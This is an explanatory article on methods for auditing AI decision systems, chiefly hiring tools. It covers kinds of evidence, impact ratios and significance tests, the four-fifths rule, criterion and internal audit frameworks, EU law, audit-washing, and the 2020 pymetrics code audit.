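# Algorithmic audit methodology: documentation review, outcome testing and what an audit of a deployed AI system should measure

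## What an AI audit is and what evidence it can use

An AI audit, or algorithmic audit, is an independent check of an AI system against a stated standard. It is meant to help hold the people who build or use the system to account. Employers use AI systems to sort job applicants, and lenders use them to decide on credit. The company that built a system usually knows more about it than the organisation that bought it, which knows more than a regulator or a rejected applicant, and audits are meant to narrow this gap.

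Some auditors read policies, technical files and code. Others measure what the system does, using either test cases they create or records of decisions about real people. Because these methods examine different things, they can lead to different verdicts on the same product.

### The four parts of an audit

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with the work of regulators, law firms, journalists and consultancies. Their definition requires an assessor independent of the engineering team, a specific target, stated expectations and the aim of accountability. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that an audit must rest on evidence. In practice, an audit needs a system with a boundary, a criterion, evidence and a conclusion someone can act on. A paper about fairness in a model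 that the researchers trained themselves, unconnected to any real product, falls outside the definition because nobody has to answer for the result.

It is hard to decide how much of a system an audit should cover. An audit of a hiring tool could cover the scoring model alone, the model plus the cut-off the employer chose, or the whole process up to the recruiter who reads the shortlist. Auditors also have to consider which settings are in use. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Balakrishnan, 2022), a summary of a paper by Briana Vecchione, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, gives the example of Amazon's facial recognition software. Amazon may recommend a confidence threshold of 99%, but the default was 80%, and at 80% the American Civil Liberties Union found that the software wrongly matched several members of Congress to mugshots. An audit at 99% would probably not have tested the software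 as police stations were using it.

An audit's boundary should also specify the period it covers. *Auditing algorithms*, a discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, notes that some companies retrain their models weekly or even daily. After retraining, earlier performance figures may no longer hold.

An audit criterion can be as loose as a published list of AI principles or as precise as a numerical threshold, and the choice can determine whether a tool passes. "The tool treats men and women alike" might mean that it selects them at equal rates, that it predicts equally well for both, or that it gives the same CV the same score under a man's or a woman's name. A tool can meet the third criterion and fail the first. The DRCF paper takes the strict view that without commonly agreed standards, an audit can offer advice but not assurance.

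Birhane and colleagues found that only some of the audits they surveyed led to the intended accountability, such as a product recall, a redesign or a ban. Australia's competition regulator reached a usable conclusion when it inspected the ranking algorithm of the hotel site Trivago. It found that the algorithm favored hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rooms, and concluded that the company had misled consumers about room rates. This audit had all four parts, and its criterion was ordinary consumer law.

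### Two origins: the accountant and the tester

The word "audit" came to AI from two sources. One is financial auditing, in which an independent professional compares an organisation's records with agreed standards and gives an opinion that outsiders rely on. Verma and colleagues take from the accounting scholar Michael Power the idea that auditing is "an active process of making things auditable", meaning that organisations and auditors have to create the records and procedures that a check needs. AI developers have mostly not done this yet. Many treat documentation as optional and too slow for the pace of their work, and some keep no adequate logs. Algorithm auditing, unlike financial auditing, is also not a regulated profession, so anyone can set up as an auditor.

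The other origin of the AI audit is the audit study, a field experiment that social scientists use to detect discrimination. Researchers send employers fictitious job applications with matching education and experience, and randomly assign each one a name such as "Emily" or "Lakisha". If applications with one name get fewer replies, the name is the likely reason. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s. Balakrishnan traces it to activist research in the 1940s and 1950s, when communities ran their own tests to publicize discrimination that was still legal.

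Sandvig and colleagues proposed turning the method on internet platforms, and they saw that this changes its character. A housing study sampled many landlords to estimate how common discrimination was, and no single landlord mattered much. An algorithm audit usually aims at one company, which may fight back. They sketched five designs:

- In a *code audit*, the researcher obtains the algorithm and reads it.
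- In a *noninvasive user audit*, ordinary users report or share what the platform showed them.
- In a *scraping audit*, a script sends the platform repeated queries and collects the answers.
- In a *sock puppet audit*, programs pose as users whose characteristics the researcher controls.
- In a *crowdsourced audit*, paid or volunteer human testers do what the sock puppets would do.

They preferred the last, largely for legal reasons. As they read US computer-crime law in 2014, a researcher risked prosecution for using a program to impersonate a user but probably not for paying a person to do the same thing, a difference they called absurd.

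### Who does the auditing

The literature uses "internal" and "external" in conflicting ways. Verma and colleagues define an internal audit as one done by the organisation's own staff. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if it has a contract with the company it audits, so even the "independent auditors" required by the EU's Digital Services Act count as internal. It is clearer to separate three cases.

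A company's own audit team can see nearly everything and act before launch, but outsiders tend not to trust its findings, and the company seldom publishes them.

A commissioned auditor is an outside firm whose contract determines its access, which may include code and staff interviews. But the client generally chooses and pays the firm, and may also help decide what question the audit addresses. Laws that require audits are typically written for this kind of auditor.

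Uninvited external auditors, mostly academics, journalists and advocacy groups, choose their own targets and criteria and publish what they find. They often have black-box access, meaning they can only submit inputs and see outputs. They also have little protection if the company retaliates or attacks their methods.

Regulators can get evidence from inside a company without being invited. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can demand data and code from a business under investigation, and the Information Commissioner's Office can run tests on site and interview staff.

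### Five kinds of evidence

The DRCF paper sorts audits into governance audits, which check policies and records; technical audits, which look at code and data; and empirical audits, which measure inputs and outputs. Audits can be ordered more finely by how close their evidence is to the effects on people.

Policies and technical files are the evidence furthest from what a system actually does. They can show that a company assessed the risks, made someone responsible and wrote down when a human must review a decision. In the DRCF paper's example of a platform that filters hate speech, a reviewer of documents would compare the company's definition of hate speech with the legal one and check which posts are supposed to go to a human moderator. The filter could still miss most of the hate speech on the platform. A company's statements can also be wrong. Google had said publicly that it would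 never hard-code its own services into the top of its search results. Sandvig and colleagues recount that the researcher Benjamin Edelman ran health-related searches in 2010 and found Google Health first every time.

Access to source code, training data and the developers' design choices lets an auditor learn which variables enter the model, what the developers optimised it for, and whether a bias control they describe exists. It can also help the auditor explain a known fault, which tests alone seldom do. The US Civil Aeronautics Board required this kind of disclosure as early as 1984. American Airlines had built its SABRE reservation system to show its own flights first on travel agents' screens, and the Board made operators of reservation systems disclose their ranking criteria and the weight of each.

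Sandvig and colleagues doubt that an auditor can learn much today by reading code, because no company's program contains a line telling it to discriminate if the applicant is not white. The harm may appear only when the code runs on a particular set of data, in which case studying the code alone would miss it. When the discussion site Reddit published part of its ranking algorithm, expert programmers publicly disagreed about what that part did. Investigators ended up feeding in data and observing the output.

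With constructed inputs, the auditor writes the test cases and can therefore change one feature, hold the rest fixed and attribute any difference in output to that feature. Matched job applications work this way, as did the digital avatars that Britain's Advertising Standards Authority created to find out whether gambling advertisements were reaching children online. Such tests give good evidence about cause but weaker evidence about scale, because they do not count how many real people were treated the same way. The inputs may also be unrealistic. Balakrishnan objects that a researcher can switch the race on a CV by changing a name, whereas a real person's race is connected to much else in that person's life.

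Logged decisions record what the system did to real people, and only they can show how often a tool in actual use advanced women and men. But they lack experimental control, so a gap between groups might come from the tool, from where the employer advertised, or from differences in the applicants' experience. The auditor also needs to know each applicant's sex or race, which many employers do not record. The log normally ends at the tool's output, so it does not show whether a hiring manager who received an even shortlist followed it.

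Evidence of what later happened to people is the closest to a system's effects. The news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending, by comparing its predictions with who had reoffended over two years. Auditors can only determine whether predictions were right by using this kind of evidence. However, it can be incomplete, because an employer, for example, never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Outcomes also depend on the whole process, including judges and managers who overrule the software, so the auditor cannot attribute them to the software alone. They also take time to observe, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

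### Selection rates, impact ratios and statistical significance

Hiring audits rely heavily on a few simple statistics, which an auditor can compute on logged decisions or on test data. If $n_g$ people from group $g$ apply and the tool advances $x_g$ of them, the group's selection rate is

$$p_g = \frac{x_g}{n_g}$$

The impact ratio divides that rate by the rate of the most successful group:

$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{p_g}{\max_h p_h}$$

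An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. New York City later based its hiring-tool law on impact ratios.

The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. For that, auditors use a significance test, commonly the two-proportion z-test. It starts from the assumption that the tool selects both groups at one underlying rate, and it measures how far the observed gap lies from what chance would produce:

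$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}, \qquad p = \frac{x_1+x_2}{n_1+n_2}$$

By convention, a gap is statistically significant when $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Chance alone produces a gap that large less than one time in twenty. The test assumes that the decisions are independent, which is doubtful if the same person appears in the records many times.

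Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.39 / 0.50 = 0.78, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 0.80. The pooled rate $p$ is 89/200 = 0.445, the denominator of the formula is about 0.070, and $z$ is 0.11 / 0.070, or about 1.6. If the tool selected both groups at the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance roughly 12 times in 100, so the data do not rule out equal rates.

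| Selected, group A | Selected, group B | Impact ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 0.78 | 1.6 | Below the line | No |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.1 | Above the line | Yes |
| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 | 1.4 | On the line | No |

With 10,000 applicants in each group and rates of 50% and 45%, both results are reversed. The ratio of 0.90 passes, but chance alone would almost never produce a gap this large ($z$ is about 7). Although the gap is proportionally small, 500 more people from group B would have advanced at group A's rate.

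Statistical significance depends heavily on sample size. If the rates stay at 50% and 39% but the number of applicants rises to about 160 in each group, the gap becomes significant, though the ratio is still 0.78. Almost any difference will be significant in a dataset of millions of records, while almost none will be with only a few dozen. So neither the ratio nor the significance test is much use without the other, or without the raw counts.

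If a tool selects 50 of 100 people from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, the ratio of the selection rates is exactly 0.8. The tool does not fail the four-fifths test, because the ratio is not below four-fifths, but it would fail if it selected one fewer person from group B.

For lenient screening tools, the ratio can also be close to 1 even when rejection rates differ widely. A tool that passes 98% of one group and 90% of another scores 0.92, although it rejects people from the second group five times as often.

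### The four-fifths rule is not the legal definition of discrimination

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978), which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) adopted jointly with three other federal bodies. The Guidelines present it as a guide to when enforcement agencies will "generally" see evidence of adverse impact, with exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger one may not count if the numbers are small and the result is not significant, or if a special recruiting drive made the pool of applicants unusual. The tool with the ratio of 0.90 might therefore have an adverse impact, and the tool with 0.78 might not. The Guidelines cover ratios "less than" and "greater than" four-fifths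 but do not mention a ratio of exactly 0.8.

Under the Guidelines, agencies look first at the "bottom line", the selection rates of the whole hiring process for a job. If those show no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine each component. An AI screening tool is often just one component, so a tool with adverse impact could escape attention if later stages offset it. Where a group is underrepresented in the job and the employer has kept no impact data, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), a technical assistance document, covers how the existing requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI.

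Liability depends on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which requires more than a statistical gap. The claimant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. This test has no 80% threshold. The EEOC acknowledges in its 2026 regulatory plan that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

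The rule is now in doubt at federal level, even as a heuristic. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It argued that liability for unequal effects, without regard to likely intent, pushes employers to make decisions by race to keep their numbers even. The government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The opinion does not amend Title VII, however, and it leaves private and state-law claims in place, as the same publication noted in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

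The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion says claimants should have to prove that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. If courts agree, an impact ratio from an employer's logs will be weaker evidence by itself, and claimants will have a greater need for tests that isolate the tool's effect.

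## Auditing documents and governance against written criteria

A documentation review judges an AI system from records about it, such as policies, technical files, test reports and interviews. Before reading them, the auditor has to decide what the records must show for the system to pass. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) gives a full list of such requirements for hiring tools under New York City's Local Law 144. All six authors work for BABL AI, a for-profit company that has used the method in its audits under that law since 2022, and they acknowledge that the company would benefit if audits became widespread.

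Lam and colleagues call their method the criterion audit. An independent, external auditor checks whether a system meets a set of conditions derived from a law or standard, and the system passes only if it meets all of them. Each condition has to be specific enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence the company can supply. Lam and colleagues took the idea from financial auditing, where the client pays the auditor but strict rules limit conflicts of interest. They also want auditors to have accredited training, though they concede that most now learn on the job.

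### How a criterion audit works

The auditor first turns the law into criteria. Local Law 144 explicitly requires only one analysis, a comparison of how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Lam and colleagues derived 14 criteria, grouped into three blocks, from the law's text and their own experience.

Eight criteria cover the disparate impact analysis, which calculates selection rates and impact ratios. The company must define the tool, describe the dataset and explain how it learned each applicant's sex and race. The data must come from the year before the analysis. If the company used test data instead of records from real use, it must show that the real records were too few. It must also report the uncertainty in each impact ratio and test whether the differences are statistically significant. For samples of 30 or more, it must use the two-proportion z-test.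 For smaller samples, where the z-test becomes unreliable, it must use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly.

Three criteria cover governance. The company must make a person, or preferably a committee, accountable for the risk of disparate impact. It must define the duties of that role and give it influence over product changes. It must also show that whoever holds the role was carrying out those duties before the audit began.

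The last three criteria cover risk assessment. The company must have assessed the tool within the past year, looking for bias at every stage from design to use. It must consider the risks from the perspectives of several affected groups and rate each risk on more than one scale, such as likelihood and severity.

The law does not mention governance or risk assessment. Lam and colleagues added them because an impact ratio depends on many discretionary choices, and an auditor cannot judge those choices without knowing who made them and what risks they considered. Their reasoning seems right, but the addition also means that a company selling audits wrote a large part of the standard it applies.

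The auditor starts with a questionnaire or staff interviews to learn how the tool works and whether the company has tested it for bias. The company then submits documents for each criterion. The auditor forms a preliminary opinion and asks for more documents or interviews where the evidence is insufficient.

Next, the auditor checks whether the evidence is true. The auditor might, for example, read official communication logs, or watch an employee rerun the bias calculation and compare the result with the figures the company submitted. The auditor then settles on a final opinion and publishes a report with the result for each criterion and for the whole audit. The company may see the report before publication, but only to point out factual errors and important omissions. Finally, the system receives a certificate that records whether it passed.

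In this version of the method, which Lam and colleagues call indirect verification, the company runs the statistical tests and the auditor reviews them. The alternative is direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests. Lam and colleagues prefer indirect verification partly because it is cheaper when a company has many algorithms, and partly because auditors who run the tests would be judging their own work. But they accept that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. Under indirect verification the company picks the data, and an auditor who does not think to ask for other records may never see them.

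### One criterion, from wording to verdict

One of the eight statistical criteria concerns what counts as success for an applicant. If a company calculates selection rates, "positive and negative outcomes of the tool shall be clearly defined". The company must justify its definition and any cut-off score. It must also list every setting that a customer can change, identify those that affect the outcome, justify their default values and disclose the values used in the analysis. An auditor applying this criterion to Amazon's facial recognition software would have had to ask about both the 80% default and the 99% threshold that Amazon may recommend.

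Suppose a vendor's tool scores 500 male and 500 female applicants for the same job, and the vendor counts a score of 70 or more as a positive outcome. Two hundred men and two hundred women reach 70, so the impact ratio is 1. The vendor submits its definition of a positive outcome, a list of settings and a note that 70 is the default cut-off. Based on these documents, the auditor might reasonably form the preliminary opinion that the vendor has met the criterion.

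But according to the vendor's risk assessment, the tool shows recruiters 25 candidates per page, ranked by score, and recruiters mostly contact people on the first page. If that page lists 16 men and 9 women, the selection rates are 3.2% for men and 1.8% for women, and the impact ratio falls to 0.56. Lam and colleagues use a similar page layout to explain why the auditor reviewing the risk assessment should talk to the one reviewing the statistics.

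For one vacancy this difference could easily be due to chance ($z$ is about 1.4), so the auditor would want figures for many vacancies. But the vendor has already failed to justify its definition of success, which counts a candidate who scores 70 even though that candidate may appear on page 16, where few recruiters will look. Unless the vendor changes the definition and repeats the analysis, it fails the criterion, and the tool therefore fails the audit.

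The vendor could then pass with an impact ratio of 0.56, because none of the 14 criteria sets a minimum. When a ratio is below 0.8, the company has to justify why the group is at a disadvantage, and the auditor decides whether the justification is good enough. The company also has to calculate statistical significance correctly, but a significant gap does not cause it to fail the audit. A pass therefore means that the company measured disparities competently and has people and procedures for dealing with them. An applicant who hears that a tool "passed a bias audit" would probably think it selects men and women at similar rates.

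The verdict also depends on the auditor. Lam and colleagues warn of opinion shopping, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve its product. They see almost nothing to stop auditors from making their audits as easy to pass as possible to win clients. An auditing firm that holds itself to stricter independence rules than the law requires takes a business risk. Lam and colleagues sell audits themselves, which makes their warning more credible, but the warning also suits a firm that presents its own audits as rigorous.

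### An audit from inside the company

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed an audit for a company's own staff to carry out before launching a product. Their framework has five stages, each producing documents that together form the audit report.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the product's purpose and its likely effects on people | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
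| Mapping | Interview staff and trace how they built the system | Map of the people involved, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Check that the development records exist | Checklist, model cards, datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rate the risks | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles | Plan for repairs, design history file, summary report |

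A model card describes what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups, and a datasheet describes where a dataset came from. The design history file comes from the medical device industry, where manufacturers must record each design decision, review and change. Raji and colleagues also borrow failure modes and effects analysis from safety engineering, in which a team works through the ways a design could foreseeably fail. Auditors use the result to decide what to test first.

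They illustrate the framework with an invented client that wants photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles. During mapping, the auditors realise that the booth may exclude autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. They then learn from the datasheet that about 78% of the people in the training photos are 45 or younger. In testing, the detector works less well for some underrepresented groups. The company could respond by retraining the model on more varied photos or leaving the feature off until a customer turns it on.

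Unlike in the indirect criterion audit, the auditors here run tests themselves, using the documents to decide which tests are worth running. But the criteria are much looser. The auditors judge the product against the company's own AI principles, such as "Privacy" or "Safety & Non-Maleficence". Raji and colleagues don't specify how close different groups' error rates must be for a product to be acceptable. A company with vague principles could therefore complete all five stages and still have no clear reason to cancel a bad product.

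The records may also be missing. Raji and colleagues say auditors can then require the product team to write them, or draft the records themselves. These records may help whoever maintains the system later, but a risk assessment written after the developers made their choices is poor evidence that they considered the risk at the time.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act relies on documentation review for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that sorts CVs for recruitment, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. The provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must prepare technical documentation. It must also run a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Before selling the system, it must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the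 system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out this check itself. Under *Annex VI* to the Act, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its monitoring after launch are consistent with that documentation. Birhane and colleagues would call this an audit only if someone independent of the engineering team did it, which *Annex VI* does not require.

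*Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets different rules for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Providers that have fully applied the EU's official technical standards may assess their own systems. Others must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Under *Annex VII* in the same edition, this body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, so the outside assessment also starts from the provider's records.

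A system that is substantially modified needs a new assessment. If the system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and other uses if it finds self-checks inadequate, but it must consider whether enough notified bodies are available. The EU amended *Article 43* in 2026, and the Commission's online text does not yet include the changes.

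The EU has postponed these requirements for hiring tools to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The EU's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Providers therefore have no official standard against which to check their systems for most of the Act's other requirements.

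Under a different law, the Digital Services Act, the EU requires the largest online platforms to have an outside audit every year. Each platform has to assess the risks its service creates and take measures against them, and the auditor checks whether it has done so. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a paper from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, points out that the auditor does not have to assess the risks independently. The auditor only has to verify that the platform made an assessment and that its measures fit its own findings, so a platform could overlook a serious risk and still have consistent paperwork. The detailed audit rules, as Lam and colleagues describe them, do require auditors to analyse the chance of missing a problem and choose their methods accordingly. The audit must also end in a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", whereas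 a tool can comply with New York's law without passing its audit.

### What auditors can learn from documents

When a tool advances fewer women than men, design records and interviews can help the auditor trace the gap to a decision about the training data, the cut-off score or one customer's settings. They can also show who made that decision and who has the authority to reverse it. Some of these decisions depend partly on what the organisation values. Raji and colleagues give the example of choosing whether to reduce false positives when doing so increases false negatives.

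Documents are also useful before a system has produced any outcomes to measure. In a second invented example, Raji and colleagues imagine a client that wants software to screen reports of child abuse. A false positive could separate a family that might have recovered, and a false negative could leave a child in danger. An auditor can recognise both risks from the project proposal, whereas reliable statistics on separated families would be available only after the harm had happened. At the proposal stage the company can still cancel the project, which Raji and colleagues consider a possible result of the audit.

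Rare harms raise the same problem even after launch. A hiring tool might reject nearly everyone who uses a screen reader, but if only five such people apply in a year, a significance test won't help much. But an auditor could learn from the test plan that nobody at the company ever tried the tool with a screen reader.

Raji and colleagues also point to industries that have relied on detailed records for decades. Commercial aviation has about one accident per two million flights, and medical device makers must document their designs from start to finish. But aviation's safety can't be credited to documentation alone, because the industry also has regulators, physical testing and public accident investigations. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which Raji and colleagues also mention, happened within this system.

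### Audit-washing and the test of whether controls operate

The main objection to documentation review is that it may reward companies for good paperwork. The German Marshall Fund paper uses the term audit-washing for audits that give false assurance of compliance with norms or laws. One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, but during the same period courts ruled against Google in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, and internal audits against a company's own principles have the same weakness.

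The hiring company HireVue advertised that its AI product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned how independent the auditors were and how much of the product they had covered. Anyone who wanted to read the result on HireVue's website first had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Because outsiders could not easily judge the audit's quality, it gave them almost no assurance, even if it was done well.

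An honest audit may also change little. In 2020, auditors commissioned by Facebook criticized its approach to civil rights as "too reactive and piecemeal" in a published report that did not focus on algorithms. Facebook's chief operating officer replied that the company would adopt more of their proposals but not all, and it had no obligation to do more. The German Marshall Fund paper counts this as a failure of accountability even though the auditors had shown independence.

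Another objection is that documents may accurately describe a system as it was designed but not as it is used. Raji and colleagues distinguish between the designers' idea of a system before release and how it behaves once people use it. Applicants may differ from the people in the training data, or customers may use the tool for a purpose the designers never considered. Raji and colleagues cite research that found large gaps between the intended and actual uses of algorithms in criminal justice and online journalism. A technical file that was correct at launch could therefore be misleading a year later.

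Defenders of documentation review can reply that a sound review checks the company's claims and tests whether the documented controls operate. Raji and colleagues note that internal financial auditors look for assurance that an organisation's governance process "is operating as intended". Lam and colleagues likewise require evidence that the people accountable for bias have done their jobs, as well as a written description of those jobs.

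Suppose an employer's policy requires a recruiter to review every application the tool rejects. The auditor could draw a random sample of 60 rejections from the log and look for the recruiter's name, the time of the review and a written reason. If recruiters had skipped 5% of all reviews, the sample would include at least one skipped review about 95% of the time, because the chance of missing them all is $0.95^{60}$, or about 0.046. If all 60 reviews are complete, the employer is very probably following its policy in most cases.

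This answers much of the criticism that documentation review only checks paperwork, because an employer cannot pass such a test by writing a policy and ignoring it. But a control can operate exactly as documented and still protect nobody. The recruiters might review every rejection in ten seconds and never overturn one. To find out whether the reviews make a difference, the auditor would have to do outcome testing, by counting how often recruiters overrule the tool and having someone reassess a sample of rejected applicants without seeing the tool's score.

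## The 2020 audit of pymetrics' code and documentation

In the summer of 2020, four computer scientists at Northeastern University in Boston audited the hiring software of pymetrics, a start-up founded in 2013. They read the company's documentation, then read and ran its source code to check whether the software did what the documents described. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues believed it might be the first publicly documented algorithm audit by outside investigators working with a willing company.

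### From online games to a shortlist

Applicants play twelve online games adapted from psychological studies. Nobody wins or loses. The software records how each person plays and turns the record into 64 numbers, which pymetrics calls traits.

To build a model for a job, pymetrics first has the employer's current staff in that job play the same games. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a conference paper by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the next steps. The auditors wrote it with four people from pymetrics, including its chief executive, Frida Polli. The company assembles an "in group" of 50 to 100 of the employer's best performers and an "out group" of past players who resemble the likely applicants. The model learns to tell the two groups apart, so applicants who play like the employer's best staff score highly. Those at or above the 70th percentile are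 usually "Highly Recommended", those between the 50th and the 70th are "Recommended", and the rest are "Not Recommended". Employers can ask for other thresholds.

A model that imitates current staff may also reproduce their demographic make-up, so pymetrics tests each model before release on a third dataset, the bias set. This set typically contains more than 10,000 past players who have disclosed their sex and race, selected so that each group is equally represented. The company then computes the impact ratio of the group with the lowest pass rate, once for sex and once for race. The model passes the four-fifths rule if both ratios are at least 0.8.

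The software searches many combinations of traits for a model that predicts well and passes this test at both the 50th and 70th percentiles. A data scientist can manually remove traits closely tied to sex or race. If no model passes, pymetrics goes back to the employer to reconsider which employees to base the model on. If that fails too, pymetrics releases no model.

### Money, secrecy and access

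Under its contract with Northeastern University, pymetrics paid the university a grant of $104,465. The auditors describe the payment as up-front, though it came in three instalments, the last due up to 30 days after the project ended. The final report was due 30 days after that. According to Wilson and colleagues, all the money arrived before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics could not withhold payment over a bad result.

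The auditors could publish whatever they found. pymetrics could read a publication 30 days in advance and ask Northeastern to remove proprietary information. It could also start fixing any problems and have the fixes recorded in the report, but it could not edit the findings. The confidentiality terms covered source code, data and internal manuals, and Christo Wilson, the lead auditor, promised not to take a job with a competitor. Northeastern published the contract, this promise, the budget and the report on a web page called *Algorithm Audits*, but left out a section of the report on how pymetrics trains its models.

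pymetrics gave the auditors eight notebooks, which are files that hold the code for building a model along with its results. One was a blank template. The company had drawn five at random from its work of the previous six months, and had chosen another because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The last came with the datasets behind the model, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. Afterwards they watched a pymetrics data scientist build and release a model, to confirm that the company really used the code they had studied.

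Five random notebooks are a small sample for a company that had more than 600 active client engagements between January and October 2020. If one model in ten had differed from the standard code, a random sample of five would have included none of those models 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith, meaning that the code and data they received represented the real system.

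The auditors did not tell pymetrics which tests they would run, but the contract already mentioned one, training models on samples made up entirely or almost entirely of white men.

### What the auditors checked

The auditors first read the code and found that it calculated the ratio correctly for all seven groups listed in the company's documents (men, women, and five racial and ethnic categories). All the completed notebooks used the same code except one, which pymetrics had heavily modified for a client. The company's guide to fairness testing also calls for tests of statistical significance, but the published findings cover only the ratio. The omission could matter because, in a dataset this large, a gap can satisfy the four-fifths rule and still be far too big to be due to chance.

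The auditors then looked for direct discrimination, in which a model uses sex or race as an input, and found none. The training data contained no demographic information and no obvious stand-ins for it, such as postcodes. Only the bias set, which the company used to evaluate models and traits, included people's sex and race.

The third check tested whether an employer that wanted a biased model could get one by sending pymetrics manipulated gameplay data. Such an employer might submit data only from white men, or have one employee play the games 50 times and present the results as coming from 50 people. The auditors fed manipulated data into the software, but every path through the code led to the bias test, so the software either found a model that passed or failed to produce one. This is good evidence that a client could not easily corrupt the process. The bias test offers less protection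 against pymetrics itself, whose staff controlled the code and chose the bias set.

The fourth check concerned pymetrics' data scientists. The software did not stop them from skipping the bias test and uploading a model, and the system that hosted the finished models did not repeat the test. pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions, in which the data scientist had to copy key figures, such as each group's pass rate, and explain any departure from the usual procedure. A second data scientist then reviewed the notebook and the checklist. Wilson and colleagues judged this a reasonable safeguard against negligence and sabotage. They based this judgment on the review's design and gave no figures on how often the second reviewer had caught a mistake. An auditor could have tested whether the review worked in practice by planting a faulty model among those awaiting review.

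The last check concerned missing data, which occurs when players skip part of a game or lose their connection. pymetrics filled each gap with the median value of that trait. This could distort the results, because Black players tended to have more gaps and the groups differed on many traits. To test the median, the auditors took the 8,120 players in one bias set who had no gaps, deleted between 10% and 50% of their values, and filled the gaps by seven methods. The median produced values that differed from the real ones more often than those of any other method.

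The auditors then refilled the missing values in the bias set using each of the other methods and retested the client's model. Its ratio hardly changed, and the model passed at thresholds up to the 80th percentile. pymetrics had chosen a poor method, but a better one would have given the same result, at least for this model. Wilson and colleagues do not report a pass at the 90th percentile, a cut-off that an employer with ten applicants for every interview slot might use.

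Overall, the auditors were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit", subject to its limits.

### Questions outside the scope

Before the work began, the auditors agreed not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or of the groups to compare. They also agreed not to examine combinations of sex and race. A model can pass for each separately and still treat one combination badly. Suppose 100 people in each of four groups play the games:

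| Group | Number who pass (of 100) |
|---|---|
| White men | 40 |
| White women | 50 |
| Black men | 50 |
| Black women | 30 |

The pass rate is 45% for men and 40% for women, a ratio of 0.89. It is also 45% for white players and 40% for Black players. The model therefore satisfies the four-fifths rule for both gender and race, but Black women pass at only 0.6 times the rate of white women or Black men.

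According to the conference paper, pymetrics was interested in testing such combinations but saw a legal risk. Passing the test might require choosing a model that predicted less well, and the company could not point to a regulation that required this. That may explain its decision, but Black women who apply still lack the protection such a test could offer.

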